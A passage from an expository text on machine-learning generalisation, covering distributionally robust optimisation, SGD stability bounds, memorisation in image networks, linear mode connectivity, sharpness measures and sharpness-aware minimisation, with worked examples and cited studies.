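For other losses, the penalty has the same form when the radius is small. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) shows that the penalty is $r$ times the steepest rise in loss between a training point and any other possible point. If the loss is steepest close to the training points, this steepest rise is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a linear classifier, it is the norm of the weights.

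Under the same formula, robust training sometimes changes nothing. A shop that orders stock before it knows the demand, for example, loses a fixed amount for each unit of surplus or shortage. The steepest slope is therefore the same for every order size between the lowest and highest past demand. Adding the same penalty to every option doesn't change the ranking, and Gotoh and colleagues find that the robust order equals the ordinary one over a wide range of radii.

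### Reweighting the sample

The opponent may instead keep the training examples where they are and change only their weights. Let example $i$ have the loss $\ell_i$ and the new weight $q_i$, and write $u_i=nq_i-1$ for the relative change in its weight. A chi-squared ball of size $\varepsilon$ requires that $\frac1{2n}\sum_i u_i^2\le\varepsilon$. The changes average to zero, so the rise in the average loss is the covariance of $u_i$ and $\ell_i$, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. As long as no weight would have to become negative, the worst average is

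$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{sd}(\ell).$$

DRO with this set therefore penalises the spread of the losses. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.2 on half the examples and 0.8 on the other half, and another has a loss of 0.52 on all of them. The ordinary averages are 0.50 and 0.52, so ordinary training picks the first solution. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the opponent can raise the weight of the harder half from 50% to 60%. This raises the first solution's average to 0.56 and leaves the second's at 0.52, so robust training picks the second.

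A different set leads to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level 90%, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 10% of the examples. If the opponent may move a share $\varepsilon$ of the total weight onto those examples, the highest average loss it can cause is the ordinary average plus a penalty, which is $\varepsilon$ times the gap between CVaR and the ordinary average. Gotoh and colleagues derive such a penalty for each common set and show that, under mild conditions, each penalty measures some kind of spread.

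The kinds of spread can rank solutions differently. For example, solutions C and D both have an average loss of 0.54 on ten examples. C has a loss of 0.6 on nine examples and 0 on the tenth, while D has a loss of 0.5 on nine and 0.9 on the tenth.

| What the opponent may do | Measure of spread | Solution C | Solution D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change weights within a chi-squared ball | Standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.12 |
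| Raise each weight by at most a small fraction | Average minus smallest loss | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Move a small share of weight onto the worst tenth | CVaR minus average | 0.06 | 0.36 |

D is more robust in the first two rows, and C is more robust in the third. The second set seems a strange choice for safety, because it penalises C for doing unusually well on one example and hardly penalises D for its one large loss. Gotoh and colleagues point out that reducing one kind of sensitivity can increase another, so a DRO solution may be more fragile than the ordinary one under changes outside its set.

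### How large the set should be

An analyst can choose the radius to cover sampling error. For a chi-squared ball, the worst average then matches the usual upper confidence limit on a mean. At 95% confidence, that limit is the average plus $1.645/\sqrt n$ standard deviations. The corresponding radius is $\varepsilon\approx1.35/n$, or 0.0068 for 200 examples. As the data grow, the radius shrinks and DRO approaches ordinary training.

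Covering sampling error with a Wasserstein ball can take far more data when there are many features. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) write that early guarantees required the ball to contain the true distribution. For $n$ examples and $d$ features, its radius then shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ exceeds 2, so with ten features, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many examples. Later results for linear models and other structured problems need a radius of only about $1/\sqrt n$. One of these results requires only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best solution as the true one.

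A radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows can't protect against a shift that stays the same size. A fixed radius can, but choosing one means assuming how far future data will shift, and the training sample contains no evidence for that assumption. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. They therefore assume that the analyst knows something about the shift, such as its size or direction.

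Their August 2026 preprint bounds the excess loss of a DRO solution at the new source, compared with the best solution there. If the new source lies at a Wasserstein distance $D$ from the training source, the bound is

$$G\max(D-r,\,0)+\Lambda_r+(J_S-J_T)+\text{a sampling term of order }1/\sqrt n.$$

Here $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data, and $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the lowest achievable losses at the training source and the new source. $\Lambda_r$ is the most the opponent can raise the loss of the best solution for the training source. A larger radius leaves less of the shift uncovered but increases $\Lambda_r$. Ordinary training has the same kind of bound with $r=0$. Both bounds are upper limits, so a smaller bound for DRO doesn't prove that DRO has the smaller error.

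Li and colleagues' own example shows that a radius may achieve little. A learner chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of $|1-xz|$, where $z$ is always 1 in the training source. Ordinary training chooses $x=1$. Within a radius $r$, the worst expected loss is $1-x+rx$, so DRO also chooses $x=1$ for every radius below 1 and switches to $x=0$ for every radius above 1. The first two terms of the bound add up to the larger of $D$ and $r$, which is never less than their sum under ordinary training, $D$.

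Robust satisficing replaces the radius with an acceptable training loss, which the analyst chooses. The learner then minimises the rate at which the expected loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. In the example, accepting a training loss of 0.6 gives $x=0.4$.

| Value of $z$ after the shift | Ordinary training, or DRO with $r<1$ | Robust satisficing | Lowest possible loss |
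|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |

Robust satisficing greatly reduces performance when there is no shift and improves it when the shift is large. Comparing the bounds more generally, Li and colleagues find that DRO performs better if the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing performs better if the analyst knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

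### Is the worst case too cautious?

Critics object that the worst distribution in the set rarely occurs, so the learner gives up accuracy for unnecessary protection. A portfolio experiment by Bertsimas and colleagues suggests that the sacrifice can be small. They used 300 monthly returns on ten assets and compared portfolios that balance expected return against the probability of a loss. On the historical returns, two of the three robust versions came close to the exact solution, whose probability of a loss was at most 2 to 3 percentage points lower. When the researchers randomly changed each return by up to 2%, at least one robust version beat every exact solution. The third robust version was more conservative to begin with, but the noise barely affected it. These changes were small and random, so the experiment provides little evidence about performance in a market that behaves differently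 from the past.

Gotoh and colleagues answer the charge by measuring the benefit of the caution. They plot average loss against sensitivity for a range of radii, and the analyst picks a point on the curve. A larger radius is worth having if it greatly reduces sensitivity and raises the average loss only a little. They see no reason why a radius set by a conventional 95% confidence level should give good results on new data. They also concede that DRO isn't guaranteed to lower the average loss on new data, and that any improvement is likely to be small. This seems a fair defence of DRO as insurance, but the analyst still has to decide which kind of sensitivity matters.

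Another reply is to remove implausible distributions from the set. A single Wasserstein radius lets the opponent make all its changes in one region. If half the data lie in each of two regions and the radius is 0.2, the opponent can move all the probability in one region by 0.4 and leave the other untouched. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set a separate limit for each region. With a limit of 0.1 per region, the average move in either region is at most 0.2. They report that this can lead to better decisions in simulations, and leave guarantees for finite samples to later work. They argue for separate limits because sampling error tends to spread evenly when data are plentiful and uniformly distributed. A real shift may not spread evenly, and equal limits would exclude a large shift confined to one region.

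### Which features the opponent may change

The earlier two-feature learner shows why a large radius may not help against a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is right on 190 of the 200 training examples and the core feature is right on 160. Reweighting the sample can reproduce the shortcut's fall to 10% accuracy if the chi-squared ball has a size of about 7.6, which is more than 1,000 times the size that covers sampling error.

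Even with a ball that large, DRO chooses the shortcut. Under the zero-one loss, the opponent's best strategy is to move weight onto the solution's errors, which is easier when the solution makes more errors on the sample. At $\varepsilon=7.6$, the opponent can raise the shortcut's error rate to 90%, but it can raise the core feature's to 100% by putting all the weight on the 40 examples where the core feature is wrong. No radius makes the shortcut's worst-case error rate higher than the core feature's, because the shortcut has a lower ordinary error rate.

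The set is too broad because it includes sources where the core feature fails. Suppose the analyst allows only reweightings that keep the core feature right 80% of the time. The worst error rates at the same radius are then 90% for the shortcut and 20% for the core feature, so DRO selects the core feature. To impose this restriction, however, the analyst must already know which feature to trust.

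The two side-by-side thermometers pose the same problem. Suppose the engineer expects only the second one to change, and lets the opponent shift its column of readings by a length of 0.5. That shift is small compared with the column's length, which is 10 with 100 examples, but the two thermometers' readings are so similar that the learner drops the second thermometer and gives the first a weight of about 2. In the second building, where the readings are uncorrelated, the excess squared error is then about 0.01 if the correct weights are 2 and 0, and about 2.0 if they are 1 and 1. Ridge regression, whose opponent may alter both columns, had nearly the reverse result.

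## Neural networks trained by gradient descent

Ridge regression and robust optimisation build a preference for stable solutions into the objective. Neural networks are usually trained by a simpler procedure, gradient descent. A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Stopping it early can have much the same effect as adding a penalty to the objective, even though the procedure includes no explicit preference for stability.

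Suppose the engineer with two side-by-side thermometers minimises the average squared error by gradient descent, starting from weights of zero with a step size of 0.1. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance μ, each step removes a fraction 0.2μ of the remaining distance to the least-squares solution. That is 40% per step for the sum of the two weights, which settles within about 20 steps, but only 0.02% for their difference. After 50 steps, the difference has moved only 1% of the way to the least-squares solution, which is the same shrinkage as in ridge regression with λ = 0.1. Each weight then has a standard deviation of about 0.055 across samples, compared with 2.24 for least squares. This stability is lost with further training, as the standard deviation rises to 0.22 after 500 steps, 1.4 after 5,000 and 2.24 after 50,000.

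### Two runs that differ in one example

Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from one randomly chosen example or a small batch:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t, z_{i_t}),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that SGD is uniformly stable if the loss is convex and smooth and training doesn't last too long. Their proof follows two runs with the same starting weights and the same random choices, on samples that differ in one example, and bounds how far apart each step can drive them.

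At most steps, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex, such a step cannot increase the distance between the runs, provided that the step size is at most $2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the loss. With probability $1/n$, the runs use the example on which their samples differ. Each then moves by at most $\eta_t G$, where $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the weights, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta_t G$. After $T$ steps, the expected distance is at most $(2G/n)\sum_t\eta_t$. The losses at any test point differ by at most $G$ times the distance, so the uniform stability is at most

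$$\gamma = \frac{2G^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

For example, logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth convex loss, has $G = 1$ if its inputs have length at most 1. With 10,000 examples and a constant step size of 0.01, γ is 0.02 after one pass over the data, 0.2 after ten and 1 after fifty. Because the number of steps in a pass grows with $n$, more data improves the bound only if the analyst also takes smaller steps or fewer passes.

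A run that stops early may fit the data poorly, so Hardt and colleagues balance this error against the error from instability. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. If the learner uses a suitable step size and returns the average of the weights along the run, one pass gives an expected loss at most $\sqrt3\,GD/\sqrt n$ above the lowest possible training loss. For $G = D = 1$ and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.017. More passes with smaller steps can lower it only to 0.014. With a penalty on the squared weights, steps on shared examples pull the two runs together, and the stability bound stops growing with training time.

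### Why the bound weakens for networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so two runs that start close together near the top of a hill in the loss can move down opposite sides. The best general bound is that a step on a shared example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most $1+\eta_t\beta$. With a step size of $\eta_t = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, this allows the distance to grow by a factor of about 21,000 in 1,000 steps.

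Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound, because the two runs are identical until they reach the example on which their samples differ. The probability that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. If the step size also shrinks at least as fast as $c/t$, the steps are already small by the time the runs separate. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

$$\gamma = \frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,(2cG^2)^{1/(\beta c+1)}\,T^{\,\beta c/(\beta c+1)}.$$

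The table gives the bound for 50,000 examples and $G = \beta = 1$. A bound above 1 is useless because the loss can't change by more than 1.

| Passes over the data | $c = 1$ | $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.018 | above 1 |
| 10 | 0.040 | above 1 |
| 100 | 0.13 | above 1 |

The column for $c=1$ looks good, but it requires a step size below 1/50,000 after the first pass. In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) object that such bounds typically become vacuous when the number of steps far exceeds the sample size, which is when they expect large networks to fit their training data perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent, which uses the whole sample at every step, has no initial period in which the two runs are identical, and Hardt and colleagues show that it is not uniformly stable for non-convex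 losses.

Real networks were more stable than the theory guarantees. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same seed on samples that differed in one randomly chosen example. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. Halving the step size typically halved the generalisation gap. When the differing example came at the first step, the weights could separate much faster, which supports the role the proof gives to the initial period.

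### Networks that fit random labels

A low bound on uniform stability would explain why a network does well on new data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed by experiment that no such bound can exist for fully trained networks. The researchers replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained the same networks with the same settings. The table shows the results without explicit regularisation. With true labels, all four networks reached at least 99.8% accuracy on the training images.

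| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10 but did not stop Inception.

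Inception's generalisation gap on random labels is about 90 points. Average stability equals the expected gap, so it is also about 0.90 on that source. Uniform stability is a worst case over all samples, including randomly labelled ones, so it must be at least 0.90 for this training procedure, even when the labels are real and the gap is only 14 points. A better proof can't give a useful bound, because uniform stability itself is too large. Hardt and colleagues' theorem is consistent with the experiment only because its bound is so weak for this many steps.

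*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that gradient descent is not limited to a simple subset of the functions that a network could represent. Such a subset would contain no function that fits random labels, so the training error on those labels would have stayed high.

Average stability depends on the labels, and on real photographs it is 14 points for the Inception network. But it equals the expected gap between training and test error, so measuring it doesn't explain the gap. A useful theory would have to derive average stability from properties of the images and the training procedure. Even a small gap would not explain why the network fits the real labels with a rule that works. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a small class of functions keeps the gap small, but only a class suited to the problem also gives a low training error.

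### When accuracy requires memorisation

The networks also fit odd and mislabelled examples in real data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner may have to do this to be accurate when the data contain many rare kinds of example, such as photographs of birds in unusual poses.

Suppose a learner trains on a sample of 10,000 animal photographs. In the source of the sample, 10% of photographs show 1,000 uncommon kinds of scene, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. Another 10% show 100,000 extremely rare kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. The learner cannot work out the label for a kind it has not seen. About 368 of the uncommon kinds and 990 of the extremely rare ones will appear exactly once in the sample. If the learner memorises all 1,358 labels, it gains about 3.8 percentage points of accuracy on new photographs, compared with getting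 all these kinds wrong. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 368 uncommon kinds, but the learner cannot tell from a single photograph how common its kind is, so it has to memorise the other 990 as well.

The same applies to wrong labels. If a photograph is the only one of its kind, its label is still the best guess, as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. If the sample contains many similar photographs with a different label, memorising the one labelled differently doesn't help and may do harm.

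Feldman measures how much an algorithm memorises example $i$ by

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[A(S)\text{ is right on }z_i]-\Pr[A(S^{\setminus i})\text{ is right on }z_i],$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the sample without that example and the probability is over the seed. This is instability at the removed example, and its average over examples and samples is the expected generalisation gap. On such data, therefore, a learner with a small gap must give up some accuracy.

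Feldman estimates the error added by not memorising, using 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds, where the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't memorise has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

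Differentially private training prevents a network from memorising individual labels, but it reduces accuracy. Feldman cites accuracies of 98% with privacy and 99.2% without it on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 82.7% and 92.8% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds noise, so we can't tell from these differences how much memorisation alone contributes to accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data sets.

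### Measuring memorisation in images

To test the theory directly, a researcher would have to remove each training image in turn and retrain many times without it. For 50,000 images that means millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, devised a method that needs far fewer. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, so about 1,400 networks were trained on any given image and about 600 were not. Comparing the two groups gave an estimate of how much that image influenced each prediction. They also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST and 4,000 on CIFAR-100.

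About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that including the image in training raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random 32%. The memorised images were unusual photographs, outliers and labelling errors. MNIST, whose images vary much less, had far fewer memorised examples.

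The theory also predicts that single training images will decide the outcome for particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. On ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs, covering 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an influence this large. In most pairs, the two images looked clearly alike.

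These results fit Feldman's account, though the effect on overall accuracy is modest. The memorised images contribute 0.8 points more to accuracy than a random selection, and individual training images strongly influence accuracy on about 3% of test images. The covariance argument used for bagging also implies that, with 70% subsets, at most about 53 training images can each change the average accuracy on a given test image by 15 points.

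As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also tried training the whole network once and retraining only its last layer on each subset. This failed completely to detect memorised examples, so most of the memorisation must happen in the earlier layers.

### When a run stops depending on its noise

Even with a fixed sample, SGD visits the examples in a random order, and two orders can lead to different weights. One way to tell whether the difference matters is to mix the two sets of weights, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and see whether the loss rises in between. The loss barrier is

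$$\max_{0\le t\le 1} L\big((1-t)w_A+t\,w_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(w_A)+L(w_B)\big).$$

Two solutions are linearly mode connected if the loss barely rises along the straight line between their weights. Researchers usually take this to mean that the solutions lie in the same valley of the loss.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and colleagues applied this test to copies of a network trained from the same starting weights with different data orders. The copies ended up in different valleys, except for those of a small network on MNIST. But when copies shared the first part of training and received different data orders only afterward, they ended up in the same valley. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) describes the shared part as the first few passes over the data. The noise that determines which valley a run reaches therefore acts mainly early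 in training.

Two networks can make the same predictions and still have a barrier between them. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, which is the absolute value of $x$. Its hidden units have input weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units gives a second network with weights of −1 and 1 and the same predictions. Halfway between the two networks, both weights are 0, so the output is always 0. Some researchers conjecture that most barriers between trained networks would disappear if one first matched up their hidden units.

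In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) changed the training images instead of their order. They split CIFAR-10 or MNIST into two random halves and trained one copy of a network on each, with the same starting weights and order of classes. This is close to redrawing the whole sample. With batches of 32 images, there were generally barriers between the deeper networks but not between networks with one hidden layer. Larger batches or smaller steps reduced the barriers, and in many cases removed them.

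Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to the noise in SGD, whose scale is roughly $\eta(N/b-1)$ for step size $\eta$, $N$ training images and batches of size $b$. With 25,000 images and a step size of 0.001, the scale is 0.78 for batches of 32 and 0.023 for batches of 1,024. Larger batches reduce the noise, but they also tend to lead to sharper solutions, which often do worse on new data.

Solutions from the same valley also make more of the same mistakes. On CIFAR-10, pairs of deep networks from one valley predicted the same wrong class for 19.7% of test images, compared with 10.5% for networks from different starting weights. Averaging predictions gave 72.2% accuracy for networks from one valley and 78.2% for those from different starting weights. As with bagging, averaging helps more when the solutions vary.

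### How long the starting weights matter

The starting weights are another source of variation, and training does not always erase their effect. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 from random weights of different overall sizes, using ten seeds for each size. They measured how much the average test accuracy varied with the initial size. With batches of 128, every method in the table except the tuned recipe started with a step size of 0.001 and trained for 300 passes through the training data. Adam, AdamW and Muon adapt the size or direction of each step.

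| Training method | Variation in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 26.5 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |
| Tuned SGD with larger steps, momentum and weight decay | 0.0 points |

Plain SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels whatever the size of the starting weights, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with small starting weights to 58.6% with large ones. Training for 5,000 passes made almost no difference. The tuned recipe reached 94.2% at every starting size. It also used altered copies of the training images, so its higher accuracy isn't due only to removing the effect of the starting size.

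The number of passes is a poor measure of forgetting because forgetting also depends on step size. With weight decay at rate λ, each step multiplies the current weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ before applying the new gradient. After many steps, the direct contribution of the starting weights has been multiplied by about $e^{-\lambda\sum\eta_t}$. With λ = 0.01 and 100,000 steps of average size 0.005, the exponent is −5 and about 0.7% of that contribution remains. For plain SGD, Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on $\frac1b\sum\eta_t^2$. Taking ten times as many steps increases this quantity tenfold, while making each step ten times larger increases it a hundredfold.

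Their measure covers only the initial size of the weights and the average accuracy. Two seeds could give the same accuracy and still make different predictions, as they did for the two-feature learner with the 81% shortcut.

### Conditions under which a fitted network is stable

Researchers cannot prove a bound that holds for every possible sample, so recent theories assume more about the data or the solution. El Harzli and colleagues study ReLU networks, whose nonlinear function is $\max(0,x)$. The training labels are 1 and −1, and the learner picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that reproduce every label exactly. The learner counts as stable if redrawing one training example changes the output at a new input by at most a small ε with high probability, where ε shrinks as the sample grows.

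They prove that the whole network is stable if its first few layers are stable and the next layer has a weight matrix of nearly rank one. A matrix of rank one passes on a single number $s$ for each input. The layers have no constant terms, so the later layers can only multiply $s$ by one factor when it is positive and by another when it is negative. If a training example with label 1 has $s=0.5$, the factor must be 2. If redrawing another example raises this $s$ to 0.51, the factor becomes 1.96. Because the network must fit the labels, the later layers can't change much. Very small values of $s$ would need large factors, and therefore large weights, which the learner avoids.

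The bound on the change in the output is ε, the change in the early layers, multiplied by a constant times

$$1+B^{2L-k+1}+aB^{3L-k+1}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ is the position of the low-rank layer, $a$ is how far that layer may depart from rank one, and $B$ limits the size of the weights in some network that fits the data. For $L=4$, $k=2$ and $B=2$, the expression is $129+2048a$. El Harzli and colleagues show that the low-rank condition is important by constructing a case in which the early layers are stable but the next layer is not low-rank, and redrawing one example changes the output by more than a fixed amount.

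The theorem assumes without proof that the early layers are stable. It also assumes that the learner finds the smallest possible weights, which real training may only approach, and that the data are simple enough for $B$ to stay bounded as the sample grows. But it doesn't limit the number of training steps or require the weights themselves to stay close. The example of the swapped hidden units shows that requiring close weights would be too strict.

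In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) instead calculate which combinations of the training outputs a particular run could change. If two training examples have identical inputs but the labels 1 and 0, every step moves both outputs together, so the network can learn the average of the labels but not their difference. Errors of 0.5 and −0.5 remain on the training examples and cannot affect any test prediction. Litman and Guo call the combinations that the run could not change the "reservoir" and the rest the "signal channel".

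Replacing one example has its effect through the signal channel. Litman and Guo state that the expected generalisation gap is an average of self-influences, which measure how much each training example affects its own prediction. This average is the counterpart of average stability for a single run, calculated from the path that training took rather than from a worst case. They argue that within the signal channel, real patterns push the weights in a consistent direction, while the noise from random batches partly cancels. A pattern's effect grows in proportion to training time $T$, while the effect of label noise grows only as $T/\sqrt n+\sqrt{\eta T/b}$, up to constants. With $n = 10{,}000$ examples, the first noise term is a hundredth of $T$.

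The result about noise needs its own stability assumption, that replacing two examples has little effect on the relevant gradients. The theory also assumes that the network's outputs vary smoothly with its weights, which excludes exact ReLU networks. In the theory, for squared loss and continuous training, changes in the training outputs exactly determine changes in the test outputs. In an experiment, the predicted and actual test changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%. If a network fits every label exactly, no error is left in the reservoir, so the noise the network has learned must be in the signal channel.

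### When the test data come from elsewhere

For the engineer's thermometers, early stopping has the same strength and weakness as ridge regression. In the second building, the excess squared error after 50 steps is about 0.006 if the correct weights are 1 and 1, but 1.97 if they are 2 and 0.

Memorisation can become more useful after a shift. In the example with animal photographs, suppose the 1,000 uncommon kinds rise from 10% to 50% of the photographs at a new source. Memorising the 368 kinds that appeared once in training then adds about 18 percentage points to accuracy instead of 3.7, and a learner that ignored them for the sake of stability would miss that gain. However, the memorised labels would be wrong if the shift changed the correct labels of these kinds.

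Being in the same loss valley also gives little protection against changes in the training data. Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of a network on satellite images of the same places, each copy on a different light frequency. The loss barriers between copies were close to zero, but mixing two copies' weights lowered average precision by up to 15% on test images from both frequencies. The drop was larger when the frequencies were further apart.

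## Searching for flat regions of the loss

When a network can fit its training sample in many ways, the shape of the loss around each solution might give a reason to prefer one. Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move slightly, and a flat solution has low sharpness.

The argument for flat solutions is that they keep a low loss when the training sample changes. The training loss forms a surface over the space of weights, and a redrawn sample gives a slightly different surface. Suppose the only difference is that the surface slides sideways by 0.1. At the bottom of a wide basin with a curvature of 1, the loss rises by ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005. In a narrow basin with a curvature of 100, it rises by 0.5. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, note that researchers apply the same picture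 to distribution shift, which would move the surface further.

However, a new sample can shift the loss surface farther in some directions than in others. For the two side-by-side thermometers, the loss is about 2,000 times flatter along the difference of the weights than along their sum, but a new sample typically moves the minimum about 45 times as far along the difference. These two effects cancel exactly, so each direction adds 0.01 to the excess squared error of least squares with 100 examples.

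Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that flat solutions generalise better. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2016, when they found that training with large batches gave sharper solutions and less accurate networks. A later study of many small image classifiers also found a strong correlation between sharpness and poor generalisation. These studies mostly measured sharpness by the largest rise in loss within a small distance of the solution or by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction.

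### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can make a solution sharper without changing its predictions. The simplest case is a model that multiplies its input by two weights, $u$ and $v$, when the correct product is 1. With the loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$, every pair with a product of 1 is a perfect solution, and the largest curvature there is $u^2+v^2$.

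| Weights | Largest curvature | Loss after adding 0.01 to both | Loss after raising both by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 100 and 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

The same trick works on whole layers of a ReLU network. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) explains that multiplying each layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged if the constants multiply to one. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that shrinking one layer far enough, and enlarging the others to compensate, can make a linear network's sharpness arbitrarily high. The same predictor can therefore have different sharpness, measured this way, depending on its weights. This doesn't prove that flat solutions do badly. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, concludes that the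 exact definition of flatness matters.

The last column of the table suggests the remedy of changing each weight in proportion to its size. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the largest rise in loss under changes that are small relative to the weights. Multiplying a weight by 10 also multiplies its permitted change by 10, so the set of reachable predictors stays the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the same holds for the usual rescalings in modern image networks.

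Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a network labels all its training examples correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers both the loss and the sharpness without changing any of its predictions. To prevent this, researchers can divide the outputs for each input by their standard deviation before measuring sharpness.

Requiring invariance also doesn't determine which measure of flatness to use. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a linear model whose weight on each feature is a product $\beta_j=u_jv_j$. With a suitable scaling of the changes and uncorrelated features, the average rise in loss measures the sum of the sizes $|\beta_j|$, and the worst-case rise measures the largest of them. The weights (2, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 2 and a maximum of 2, while the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) have a sum of 4 and a maximum of 1. The first solution is therefore flatter on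 average, and the second is flatter in the worst case. The average measure is useful if only a few features matter and the worst-case measure if most of them do, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of the data source.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, made flatness part of the training objective. Their method, SAM, aims to solve

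$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L_S(w+\epsilon)+\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where $L_S$ is the training loss and $\rho$ is a radius that the analyst chooses, often 0.05. This is robust optimisation with an opponent who moves the weights instead of the data. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each update approximates it with two gradients:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current weights $w$, using a batch of examples.
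2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to $w+\rho g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point.
4. Go back to $w$ and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient.

In a valley with curvature 100 and a step size of 0.01, plain gradient descent reaches the bottom in one step. SAM with ρ = 0.05 keeps bouncing between the points 0.05 on either side of the bottom, where the loss is 0.125. In a valley with curvature 1, SAM eventually stays within about 0.0003 of the bottom. It can therefore settle in a wide valley much more easily than in a narrow one.

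The second gradient doubles the computation needed for each update. *Efficient Sharpness-aware Minimization for Improved Training of Neural Networks* (2021) reduces this computation partly by perturbing only a random subset of the weights. For a fair comparison, Foret and colleagues also trained the networks without SAM for twice as many passes and reported the better of the two scores. The table gives test error, averaged over five runs, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

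| Network and image augmentation | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, basic, 200 passes | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
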